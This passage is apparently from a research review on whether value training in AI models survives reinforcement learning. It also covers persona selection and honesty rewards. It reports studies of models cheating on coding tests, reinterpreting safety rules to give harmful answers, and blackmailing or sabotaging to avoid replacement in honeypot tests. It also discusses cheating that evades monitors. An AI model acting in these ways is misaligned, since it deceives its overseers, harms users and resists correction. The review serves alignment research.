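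Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, at least at the scale they tested, which was about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) and tiny compared with pre-training. Developers who use much more text might be able to break old ones too. But a model's opinions about cheating were a poor guide to what later training would teach it, so developers can't confirm that value training has worked just by asking the model about its values.

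Giving a model permission to cheat in its training prompts has limits too. The model still cheats, and may learn to do so sooner, so users get code that passes the tests without solving their problem. Researchers also remove the permission before testing for wider misconduct, so they could miss bad behavior that the model has learned to show only when it sees similar wording.

### When rewards contradict a model's rules

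Developers who train values before capabilities need to know whether the values will survive tasks that reward breaking them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model. They first gave it character training, meaning any training meant to give a model a stable set of values described in a written document. Their document told the model to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, and favour America and certain cheeses. The original model didn't favour America or those cheeses, so these preferences made it easy to check whether the model had learned the document.

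The training combined synthetic documents, supervised examples and RL with a model grader. It worked on most of these measures, but some models took harmful actions slightly more often in a test of AI agents. The researchers then used RL to reward the models for breaking the rules.

One experiment rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised in an unusual style, and penalized it for answering the same requests written in plain language. Some runs also rewarded the model for following its document on every request except the disguised harmful ones. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to disguised requests they hadn't seen in training.

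| Training | Before this RL | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No character training | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character training | at most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Character training, with continued rewards for following the document | at most 1.4% | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Character training delayed the harmful behaviour but hardly reduced its final level. Continuing to reward the values helped more, although harmful answers were still increasing when training ended. The delay may have little to do with the rule about harm. A model given the same character training without that rule gave harmful answers 59% of the time after 60 steps, about as often as the models that had learned it.

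By the end of training, the character-trained models had reasoned that their rules didn't apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, for example because a weapon was only small. This compares with 34% for the model that went through the same harmful RL without character training. Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the character-trained models still remembered their rules but interpreted them too narrowly.

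Part of the difference may come from a habit of discussing rules, since character training had included examples of reasoning about the document. About 86% of the character-trained models' seriously harmful answers included a statement that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer it, compared with 24% for the other model. But even among these answers, the character-trained models narrowed the rule much more often, in about 72% of cases compared with 25%. Reminding them of the document before they answered didn't restore their refusals, and including reasons for the rules in the document made little difference.

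This result supports the Goodfire essay's argument that a model uses its reasoning to pursue whatever aims it has. A model that can apply a principle to a new case can use the same ability to find exceptions to the principle, and training will favour the exceptions if they earn more reward. The result fits less easily with the hope that understanding a value well will keep a model faithful to it.

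In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Without character training, the rate of cheating on unfamiliar impossible coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models learned to cheat too. Filling about a quarter of each training step with questions about the document didn't reduce their cheating on these tasks, even though some questions were about not gaming a measure of success.

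The earlier values did persist in some settings, however. The character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the other model on written tasks with exploitable scoring rules, which looked nothing like the coding environments. After the training on harmful requests, lying barely increased in the character-trained models, while it increased in the model without character training. Khursheed and colleagues point out that in earlier studies where character training survived later RL, the later rewards had not favoured the opposite behaviour.

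The experiments used only one small model, and the training on harmful requests was deliberately artificial, with half the prompts in each step using the disguise. Few developers would reward misconduct that consistently. The results therefore show that strong opposing rewards can overcome character training, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### How the order of training affects which goal persists

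Most models go through several stages of training, so a later goal competes with what the model learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this competition in simple agents that move through mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, and some then trained on another object. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

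The agents kept valuing features of their original goal even when those features played no part in later training. For example, an agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still pursued blue objects and diamonds. But if the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more, and valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

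Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified version, training raises the values of the goal's two features equally until their total reaches a target:

increase in each feature = (target − current value of the goal) ÷ 2

Suppose the target is 1 and all values start at 0. Training on red diamonds raises the values of red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on red crosses adds only another 0.5, divided between red and cross.

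| Order of training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The shape that came first ends up with the higher value. If the goals share no features, as with blue diamonds and red crosses, every feature reaches 0.5 in either order.

Something similar could happen in a language model. Suppose coding tasks have taught it to aim for a high score, and developers then reward honest replies in conversations. The model may already reply honestly there because it predicts that the grader will score honesty highly. It would then get nearly the full reward without valuing honesty, so the training would do little to change its motives. This is a reason to start value training early, before the model has learned to aim for high scores in general.

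But the order of the training stages matters less than this example suggests. Brown and Young measured how well different models predicted the agents' choices, with lower scores being better. Their full model scored 0.151, and a version that left out the order of the stages scored 0.153. A version that used only the last stage scored 0.204, so the agents' choices depended on the earlier stages too.

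These agents are far simpler than language models, and the researchers trained each one only once. The mazes without a competing object never penalized an agent for keeping its old goal, which may be why the old goals persisted. This explanation fits the character-trained models, which kept some of their good conduct on tasks unlike those that rewarded bad conduct. Training values first may protect them where later training neither rewards nor penalizes them, but it helps much less where later training rewards violating them.

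### Repairing environments or adding value data

Adding value training is unlikely to stop a model from cheating if the model can tell that training apart from the tasks that reward cheating. Suppose a quarter of the training rewards honesty in conversations and the rest rewards cheating on code. A model can earn the maximum reward by being honest in conversations and cheating on code. This remains true if conversations make up half the training, because being honest in them doesn't reduce the reward for cheating on code. This could explain why the added questions about the document didn't reduce cheating in Khursheed and colleagues' coding experiment.

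Value training in another field can still improve a model's conduct in coding when the coding tasks don't strongly reward cheating. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model cheated less on impossible coding tasks after value training on health conversations alone. OpenAI's standard training data probably rewarded cheating much less often than the environments Khursheed and colleagues chose because cheating worked in them. If so, the two results are compatible, since a steady reward for cheating can overcome good conduct that could otherwise spread to coding.

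Developers can make the rewards compete by judging conduct within the coding task itself. They might subtract a penalty whenever a monitor catches the model cheating. Cheating then pays on average only if:

extra task reward from cheating > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose cheating raises the chance of passing from 20% to 100%, so it adds 0.8 to the average reward. If the monitor catches half of the cheating and the penalty is 1, the expected penalty is 0.5, and the model still gains by cheating. Raising the penalty to 2 makes the expected penalty 1.0, which outweighs the gain. But the model can still gain from any kind of cheating that the monitor rarely catches, which is the problem Byrnes describes.

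If developers remove the opportunity to cheat, they don't need to catch the model doing it. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models in the patched environments didn't develop the wider misconduct, and preventing cheating was also one of the remedies that worked for Anthropic. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties and permission prompts for a small model, in a coding task whose tests the model could overwrite and in medical conversations that partly rewarded flattery. The best of these methods performed about as well as training in an environment the model couldn't exploit, so developers may have alternatives when they can't fully repair an environment.

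Developers often can't fix every flaw in a test that a model could exploit, because tests leak and capable models find weaknesses that nobody anticipated, as GPT-OSS did when it replaced the program that ran its commands. Some tasks also have no testing program to repair. If a grader rewards flattery in medical conversations, developers have to correct its standard for a good answer.

When developers know that a task rewards misconduct, they should still repair it first, since the experiments give little reason to think that value training elsewhere will cancel the effect. But a repaired coding task teaches a model only that cheating doesn't work there, so developers still need value training for situations such as responding to a frightened patient or handling conflicting instructions.

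## Whether generalization comes from what a model learned before reinforcement learning

The argument for training values the way developers train reasoning is based on the idea that RL makes what a model learns generalize. A rival view is that generalization comes mostly from pre-training. Before RL begins, a language model has been trained on text about honest people, liars, loyal servants and rebellious robots, and it can write as any of them. On this view, RL mostly selects among these characters, and good conduct generalizes because the selected character would behave well in new situations too. The text about values and AI that a model is trained on before RL would then matter more than the amount of RL.

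### How training could select a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this view in detail. To predict text well, a model has to keep track of what the people in the text want. In one example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To predict his lukewarm reference, the model needs some understanding that he wants the job. Pre-training therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, who answers users.

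The account predicts that a training example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have written it. In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, training works like updating a belief on new evidence:

probability of a character after training ∝ probability before × chance that this character would write the example

Suppose developers train a model on code with a security hole that nobody asked for, and the model starts with three ideas of who the Assistant might be. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

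| Character | Chance of writing the code | Before training | After one example | After five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 1% | 90% | 21% | almost none |
| Careless programmer | 30% | 9% | 64% | 22% |
| Malicious programmer | 60% | 1% | 14% | 78% |

On this account, emergent misalignment happens because a malicious character would misbehave on other subjects too. With inoculation prompting, all three characters might write the requested code equally often, so their probabilities wouldn't change.

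Other odd results fit the pattern. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model began to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century, for example stating that the United States had 38 states. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant named Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that the internal activity pattern that most strongly controls misconduct also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

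Some of this evidence is easier to explain afterwards than it would have been to predict. In the online discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are badly taught rather than malicious, so the account would have fitted just as well if emergent misalignment had never appeared. If careless programmers wrote the code as often as malicious ones, the probability of malice in the table would never exceed 10%. Someone defending the account replied that the training code looks deliberately harmful, since about a sixth of the examples give every user full access to a file for no reason. The commenter conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away. But nobody has measured these probabilities in advance, so the account is better at predicting which way behaviour will spread than how far.

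### Whether strong RL leaves the characters behind

AlphaZero learned chess from its rewards alone, so RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without drawing on characters from text. It is less clear how much this happens when RL starts from a language model. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters the model has already learned, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They also consider the common view that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities, but the evidence for it is mixed. One study found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training data, while another found that small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

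Marks and colleagues accept that much larger post-training could create goals that don't belong to any character. They haven't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they didn't measure this.

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that weak RL may select among characters, but that strong RL optimizes for whatever earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would do it. Its main evidence is that heavy RL can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read, which wouldn't happen if training only made the model more like a helpful person. This suggests that RL changes more than character, but it is weaker evidence about values. A model's reasoning could become harder to read without its values changing, just as a mathematician's private notes can become unreadable without her becoming dishonest.

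Strong RL might also distort a character gradually instead of replacing it. Another commenter on the persona account drew on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of AI development, in which training for long tasks changes a model's concept of honesty until convenient phrasing no longer counts as lying. Useful subgoals, such as gathering resources, become goals themselves. The resulting character develops from the Assistant but resembles no character in the pre-training text. A similar but smaller change occurred in Khursheed and colleagues' models, which learned from contrary rewards that their rule about harm didn't cover a small weapon.

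A model can deceive people even when none of the characters it plays is dishonest. Marks and colleagues imagine developers who train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to lie, or it might learn to switch, when asked about the Games, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who therefore doesn't know the answer. Researchers who examined only the characters would find nothing wrong in the second case.

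*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account for the sake of argument but predicts that it will fail for superintelligence. A friendly character influences both which actions a model considers and which one it picks. A friendly robot making coffee wouldn't think of kicking aside a baby in its way, and would reject the idea if it did. But no superintelligence wrote the pre-training text, so a character drawn from that text gives little guidance on choices that no human has understood. The model would have to extrapolate, and the essay argues that RL on mathematics and programming would probably change its values in different ways than becoming wiser would change a person's.

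Fiction contains kind superintelligences, but human authors wrote their lines, so a model can learn their manners more easily than their judgment. A better reply is that people who enhanced their own intelligence would also have no example to follow, and that some values, such as compassion, don't obviously depend on how intelligent someone is. In any case, the essay disputes the ambitious claim that alignment keeps pace with capability, and gives little reason to doubt that character explains how values generalize in current models.

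### Demonstrations, reasons and stories

Anthropic has tested how much developers can improve a model's behaviour by changing what it learns before or alongside RL. Its earlier research found that models from several companies sometimes took drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behaviour in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its safety training, almost all of which was chat without tools. They suspect that in situations its safety training doesn't cover, a model relies on what it learned in pre-training about AIs in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

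The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. Then they generated new replies with extra instructions, for example to be open about uncertainty and firmly opposed to deception, and removed the instructions before training. These replies discussed the ethics of the choice, whereas the earlier ones had often ignored the temptation. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three honeypots, which tested for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

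| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the test much less, because the user faced the dilemma rather than the AI, and the assistant only had to talk it through. Yet training on this set worked as well as training on one 28 times larger, and the model trained on it also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated audit.

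Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the danger of training a model on scenarios too similar to a test. Anthropic trained it on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

One result complicates the conclusion that reasons generalize and demonstrations don't. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so advice on dilemmas helped little until the replies were good. Rewriting may have improved the reasoning, the recommended actions and the tone together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered.

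Most of these comparisons used supervised fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards, but they don't give figures.

Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document training, which involves no demonstrations. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), developers usually break a single specification into separate facts or values, then generate many kinds of text that each reinforce a few of them. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

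About 12,000 of the stories portrayed good mental health, with characters who set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct in the honeypots by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the psychological detail mattered, since any stories about kind AIs might have worked.

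Models learned the constitution better from documents than from the same content rewritten as chat. This may be because pre-training has already accustomed them to learning facts from documents, while chat might teach them that the Assistant tends to make up answers about itself. But the models, even Opus 4.5, still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, which suggests that a model can know a character well without fully adopting it.

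To see whether the improvement lasts, Kutasov and colleagues took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on constitutional documents, and trained them all with RL. The three models trained on documents kept their advantage throughout. But the RL environments targeted harmlessness, so they pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. The experiment doesn't show that the advantage would last through a long run of RL on mathematics and programming, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

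One of their RL experiments supports the original proposal's emphasis on variety. They added tool descriptions and more complicated instructions to ordinary chat environments without changing the users' requests. The tools were never useful for the task, yet the model improved on the honeypots slightly but significantly faster.

### The same demonstrations, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that earlier training can determine what later training teaches. The researchers wrote two specifications that gave a model the same taste in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie, but different reasons for it. One explained the taste by a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other by a fondness for American culture. In midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training, they trained one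 copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. So the conversations contributed, but the documents determined how the model generalized from them.

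For a more serious case, Li and colleagues then wrote a specification that explains why a model shouldn't cling to its own survival or protect its goals by harmful means. They tested the models as email agents. In the test, the models come across information that another system may soon replace them, and they have a chance to prevent this by doing harm.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
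|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The demonstrations were short conversations without tools, so the improvement carried over to a very different setting. Documents alone helped much less than documents and demonstrations together. Models trained on the documents first needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same level of misconduct.

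The advantage of documents may not last as the number of demonstrations grows. When Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 demonstrations, Qwen3 models trained on written reasoning alone caught up, and both groups came close to zero misconduct. They warn that the benefit of documents might not grow with heavy reasoning training, although scores this close to zero leave little room for a difference to show. The experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what RL would do to the values.

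The contents of the specification also affected how often models reinterpreted their safety policies to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases when trained on bare rules. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%, and adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. Explanations helped much less in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, where RL later rewarded the harm.

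### OpenAI's contrary result

*Alignment Pretraining* gave early support to the idea that documents can shape a model's conduct. It found that adding more documents about well-behaved AIs to the pre-training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

OpenAI used documents from the same project in its midtraining experiment, and reasoning training tended to erase the documents' effects. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (340 million tokens) in which AIs chose the aligned action. It trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which AIs chose the misaligned action, and a third copy on neither set. It then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks through supervised fine-tuning and RL, without any safety training.

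The copies ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The two copies that had read documents scored about the same on five of the seven chat tests. Of the other two, the copy with aligned documents did better on one about blackmail, and the copy with misaligned documents did better on one about concern for people's long-term well-being. Results were also inconsistent when the models acted as agents. The copy with aligned documents did best on tests of collusion and falsified logs but worst on a test of checking a long document, and the three copies' averages did not differ significantly.

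Both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more salient to the model, however the AIs in them behaved. If so, the documents helped more by showing that such situations exist than by providing behavior to imitate.

Surprisingly, scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during RL, although nothing in that training rewarded good conduct. Better reasoning may have helped the models apply standards they had already learned, or the models may have become better at recognising when they were being tested. OpenAI's experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

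### What could reconcile the results

OpenAI used about eight times as many document tokens as Li and colleagues did, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the difference. The studies also differed in several other ways.

| Study | What the documents described | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and admirable AIs | General chat, then RL for harmlessness in one experiment |
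| Li and colleagues | The values in a specification and the reasons for them | Demonstrations that follow the specification |
| OpenAI | AIs making a good or bad choice in a particular scenario | Reasoning tasks, with no safety training |

The later training is probably the most important difference. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents worked best by changing what the model learned from demonstrations of good conduct. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, but that also left no such demonstrations for the documents to influence. It could test this explanation by giving all three copies the same safety training and checking whether they then behaved differently from one another. The explanation can't be complete, though, because Kutasov and colleagues' documents reduced blackmail even when the only later training was general chat with little safety content.

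The documents' content may explain some of the rest. OpenAI's documents described what an AI did in one scenario after another, while most of Anthropic's described the character its own model was supposed to have. This difference is only partial, because OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative, and many of Anthropic's stories were about AIs in general.

The choice of tests also matters. Kutasov, Li and their colleagues relied heavily on scenarios where an AI could act badly to protect itself or its goals. OpenAI's blackmail test is the closest equivalent among its chat tests, and aligned documents helped there too. The laboratories disagree more about whether these documents improve behavior in general, which OpenAI tested more widely after reasoning training.

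Only OpenAI followed training on its documents with RL aimed purely at capability, which is the condition that matters most for reasoning models. Anthropic has used its methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, but it also changed many other parts of training in that period. Its results therefore suggest that documents can help in a full training process, but don't show how much.

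### How much the optimizer matters

The cheese experiment shows that the optimizer alone doesn't determine which values a model learns, because two models trained with the same optimizer on the same demonstrations learned different values. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but what a model learned earlier could also affect its values after RL. Suppose that nine out of ten of a model's honest replies come from concern for the user and the tenth comes from fear of getting caught. If both kinds earn the same reward, ideal RL keeps the ratio at nine to one however long training continues. If training on documents before RL changed the ratio to 99 to one, it would have made a change that the reward could not.

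But when the reward favours bad replies, making them rarer at the start only delays the point at which they take over, as in the earlier example of a flawed grader and, roughly, in Khursheed and colleagues' character-trained models. Developers who rely on documents therefore still need accurate rewards.

Good conduct can generalize without special documents, since reinforcement learning (RL) on beneficial traits improved a model's conduct on subjects the RL didn't cover without using them. But the model had also learned about honesty in ordinary pre-training, so this doesn't show that the broad generalization came from RL. Reasoning also seems to generalize broadly in large part because of pre-training, so even if values depend heavily on pre-training, that doesn't distinguish them from reasoning.

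Reasoning and values could still diverge as the amount of RL grows, because training against a verifier can keep improving a model's proofs beyond anything it has read. But if values generalize because RL selects a familiar character, further training helps less once RL has selected a good one, and may start to distort it. In that case, moderate value training could generalize further than the very large amounts the proposal calls for.

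## Rewards for honesty and consistency that can be checked

Developers could avoid some of the problems with model graders by rewarding good conduct that a program can score. Researchers have tried this with the confidence a model states, the factual claims it makes, and the way its answers change when a user flatters or pressures it. If these rewards work, developers could train at least some aspects of honesty the same way they train reasoning.

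### Scoring a stated confidence

Ordinary RL for reasoning gives a model no incentive to be honest about its uncertainty. A right answer earns 1 whether the model worked it out or guessed, and a wrong answer earns 0 however sure the model sounded. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and changed the reward to:

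reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

To see why, let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. With probability p the model earns 1 − (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it earns −q². The average is therefore:

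p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only (q − p)² depends on the stated confidence, and this penalty disappears when q equals p. What remains is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer that is most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
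|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The reward needs both its correctness term and its Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model that has a 60% chance of being right and honestly states 0.6 would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy), can encourage this trick. The trick also works with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, even when a right answer earns an extra point, because that rule's penalties have no upper limit. Honestly stating 0.6 would then earn about −0.07 on average, still less than 0.

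### How far calibration carried over

Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained another copy of the model with a reward for correct answers only, and tested both models on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions covering mathematics, science, trivia and common sense.

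| Measure | Before RL | Reward for correct answers | Reward for correct answers and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Accuracy, other tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Calibration error, other tests | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Telling right from wrong, HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Telling right from wrong, other tests | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

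Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It can be zero even if the confidence is uninformative. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time on half its questions and 30% on the other half. If it always states 0.6, it has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust. The Brier-based reward does discourage this, because it averages 0.36 when the model always states 0.6 and 0.45 when the model states 0.9 on the first half and 0.3 on the second. Because calibration error misses this problem, the last two rows show how often the model gives a right answer more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

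In this experiment, honesty about confidence transferred better than accuracy did. Accuracy rose by 22.4 points on HotpotQA but only 2.9 elsewhere, so the ratio of the gain elsewhere to the gain on HotpotQA was 0.13. The same ratio was 0.38 for calibration error and 0.93 for telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the ratios were 0.19 for accuracy, 0.69 for calibration error and 0.64 for telling right answers from wrong ones.

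These ratios compare different scales, and some of the accuracy gain on HotpotQA probably came from learning to phrase answers in the exact form the program accepted, which wouldn't help elsewhere. But the result still counts against the view that capability always generalizes further than alignment. The result also depended on what the researchers rewarded. Prompting the other copy to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the calibration-trained model had an error of 0.09 without that analysis.

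Damani and colleagues acknowledge that a calibration error of 0.21 is still high. On unfamiliar questions, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers argue that such hallucinations (plausible but false statements) begin in pre-training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the resulting model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

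*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier proof of this kind. "Calibrated" there refers to how well a model's probabilities fit the text it learned from, so the proof doesn't rule out a model that states its confidence accurately and admits what it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how benchmarks score answers. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. The tenth uses a model grader whose rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented details. A developer who trains a model to admit ignorance can therefore expect it to rank lower on most leaderboards.

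They propose choosing a confidence threshold t and scoring answers as follows:

- right answer: +1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −t/(1 − t)

Answering then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

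Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its confidence threshold, so that one model can be cautious about a drug dose and still guess in a quiz. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) distinguishes following such thresholds from abstaining more often. A model that abstains more often might have become equally cautious at every threshold, and so refuse the quiz question too.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the version of this rule with t = 0.5, in which a wrong answer loses 1 point. Suppose a model trained with GRPO produces two attempts at a question, one wrong and one that admits ignorance. If only right answers earn reward, the two attempts score the same and the model learns nothing from them. With scores of −1 and 0, the advantages are −1 and +1, so training favours the admission.

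They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a question-answering benchmark called CRAG and tested it on three others. The model also received documents from a search, which didn't always contain the answer.

| Test | Wrong answers, before and after | Right answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CRAG (used in training) | 43.5% → 19.4% | 48.8% → 56.6% |
| Natural Questions | 50.7% → 24.9% | 44.9% → 53.7% |
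| HotpotQA | 49.0% → 14.9% | 44.6% → 52.3% |
| MuSiQue | 73.0% → 15.9% | 12.5% → 15.0% |

Wrong answers fell more on the untrained tests than on CRAG, partly because there were more of them at the start. All four tests ask for facts, but wrong answers also fell slightly on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, from 16.3% to 12.7%. A supervised method, which taught a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had repeatedly failed, carried over much worse. That model abstained too readily, declining 91.3% of the arithmetic problems and solving only 2.4%.

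Training a model to admit ignorance can also lower its accuracy. On CRAG, a copy rewarded only for right answers was 60.3% accurate, about four points higher than the model trained to admit ignorance, but it gave twice as many wrong answers. When Wei and colleagues trained a Qwen model without search documents, its accuracy fell from 30.6% to 24.9%, while its wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, which no program can determine.

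The same scoring could help with coding tasks that have faulty tests. Suppose 14 of a model's 16 attempts fail, one reports that the test is wrong, and one passes by cheating. If failures score −1 and the honest report scores 0, the report's advantage rises from about −0.26 to +1.54. But cheating's advantage is still +3.44, so the model learns cheating faster than it learns reporting.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL improved a model's recall of facts on questions it hadn't been trained on, but not on sets such as SimpleQA, where its initial accuracy was close to zero. RL has almost no right answers to reinforce on such questions, so admitting ignorance may be the only good behaviour it can reward. The gains also collapsed when strict text matching replaced the language model that checked whether an answer meant the same as the known one. Even simple facts may therefore need a model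 grader, but people can find the grader's errors if it has an answer key.

### Checking claims against sources

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) checks long answers one claim at a time, because a biography or a medical explanation has no single right answer to compare it with. A language model splits the answer into factual claims, a program searches the web for evidence on each, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. The answer's precision is the fraction of its claims that are supported.

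Reasoning training seems to make this kind of accuracy worse. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision on six sets of questions, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training.

But rewarding precision alone encourages a model to say little. An answer with one safe claim scores 100%, while one that gets 45 of 50 claims right scores 90%, although the second is usually far more useful. When Chen and colleagues had a model write ten answers to each question and fine-tuned it on the most precise, the average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

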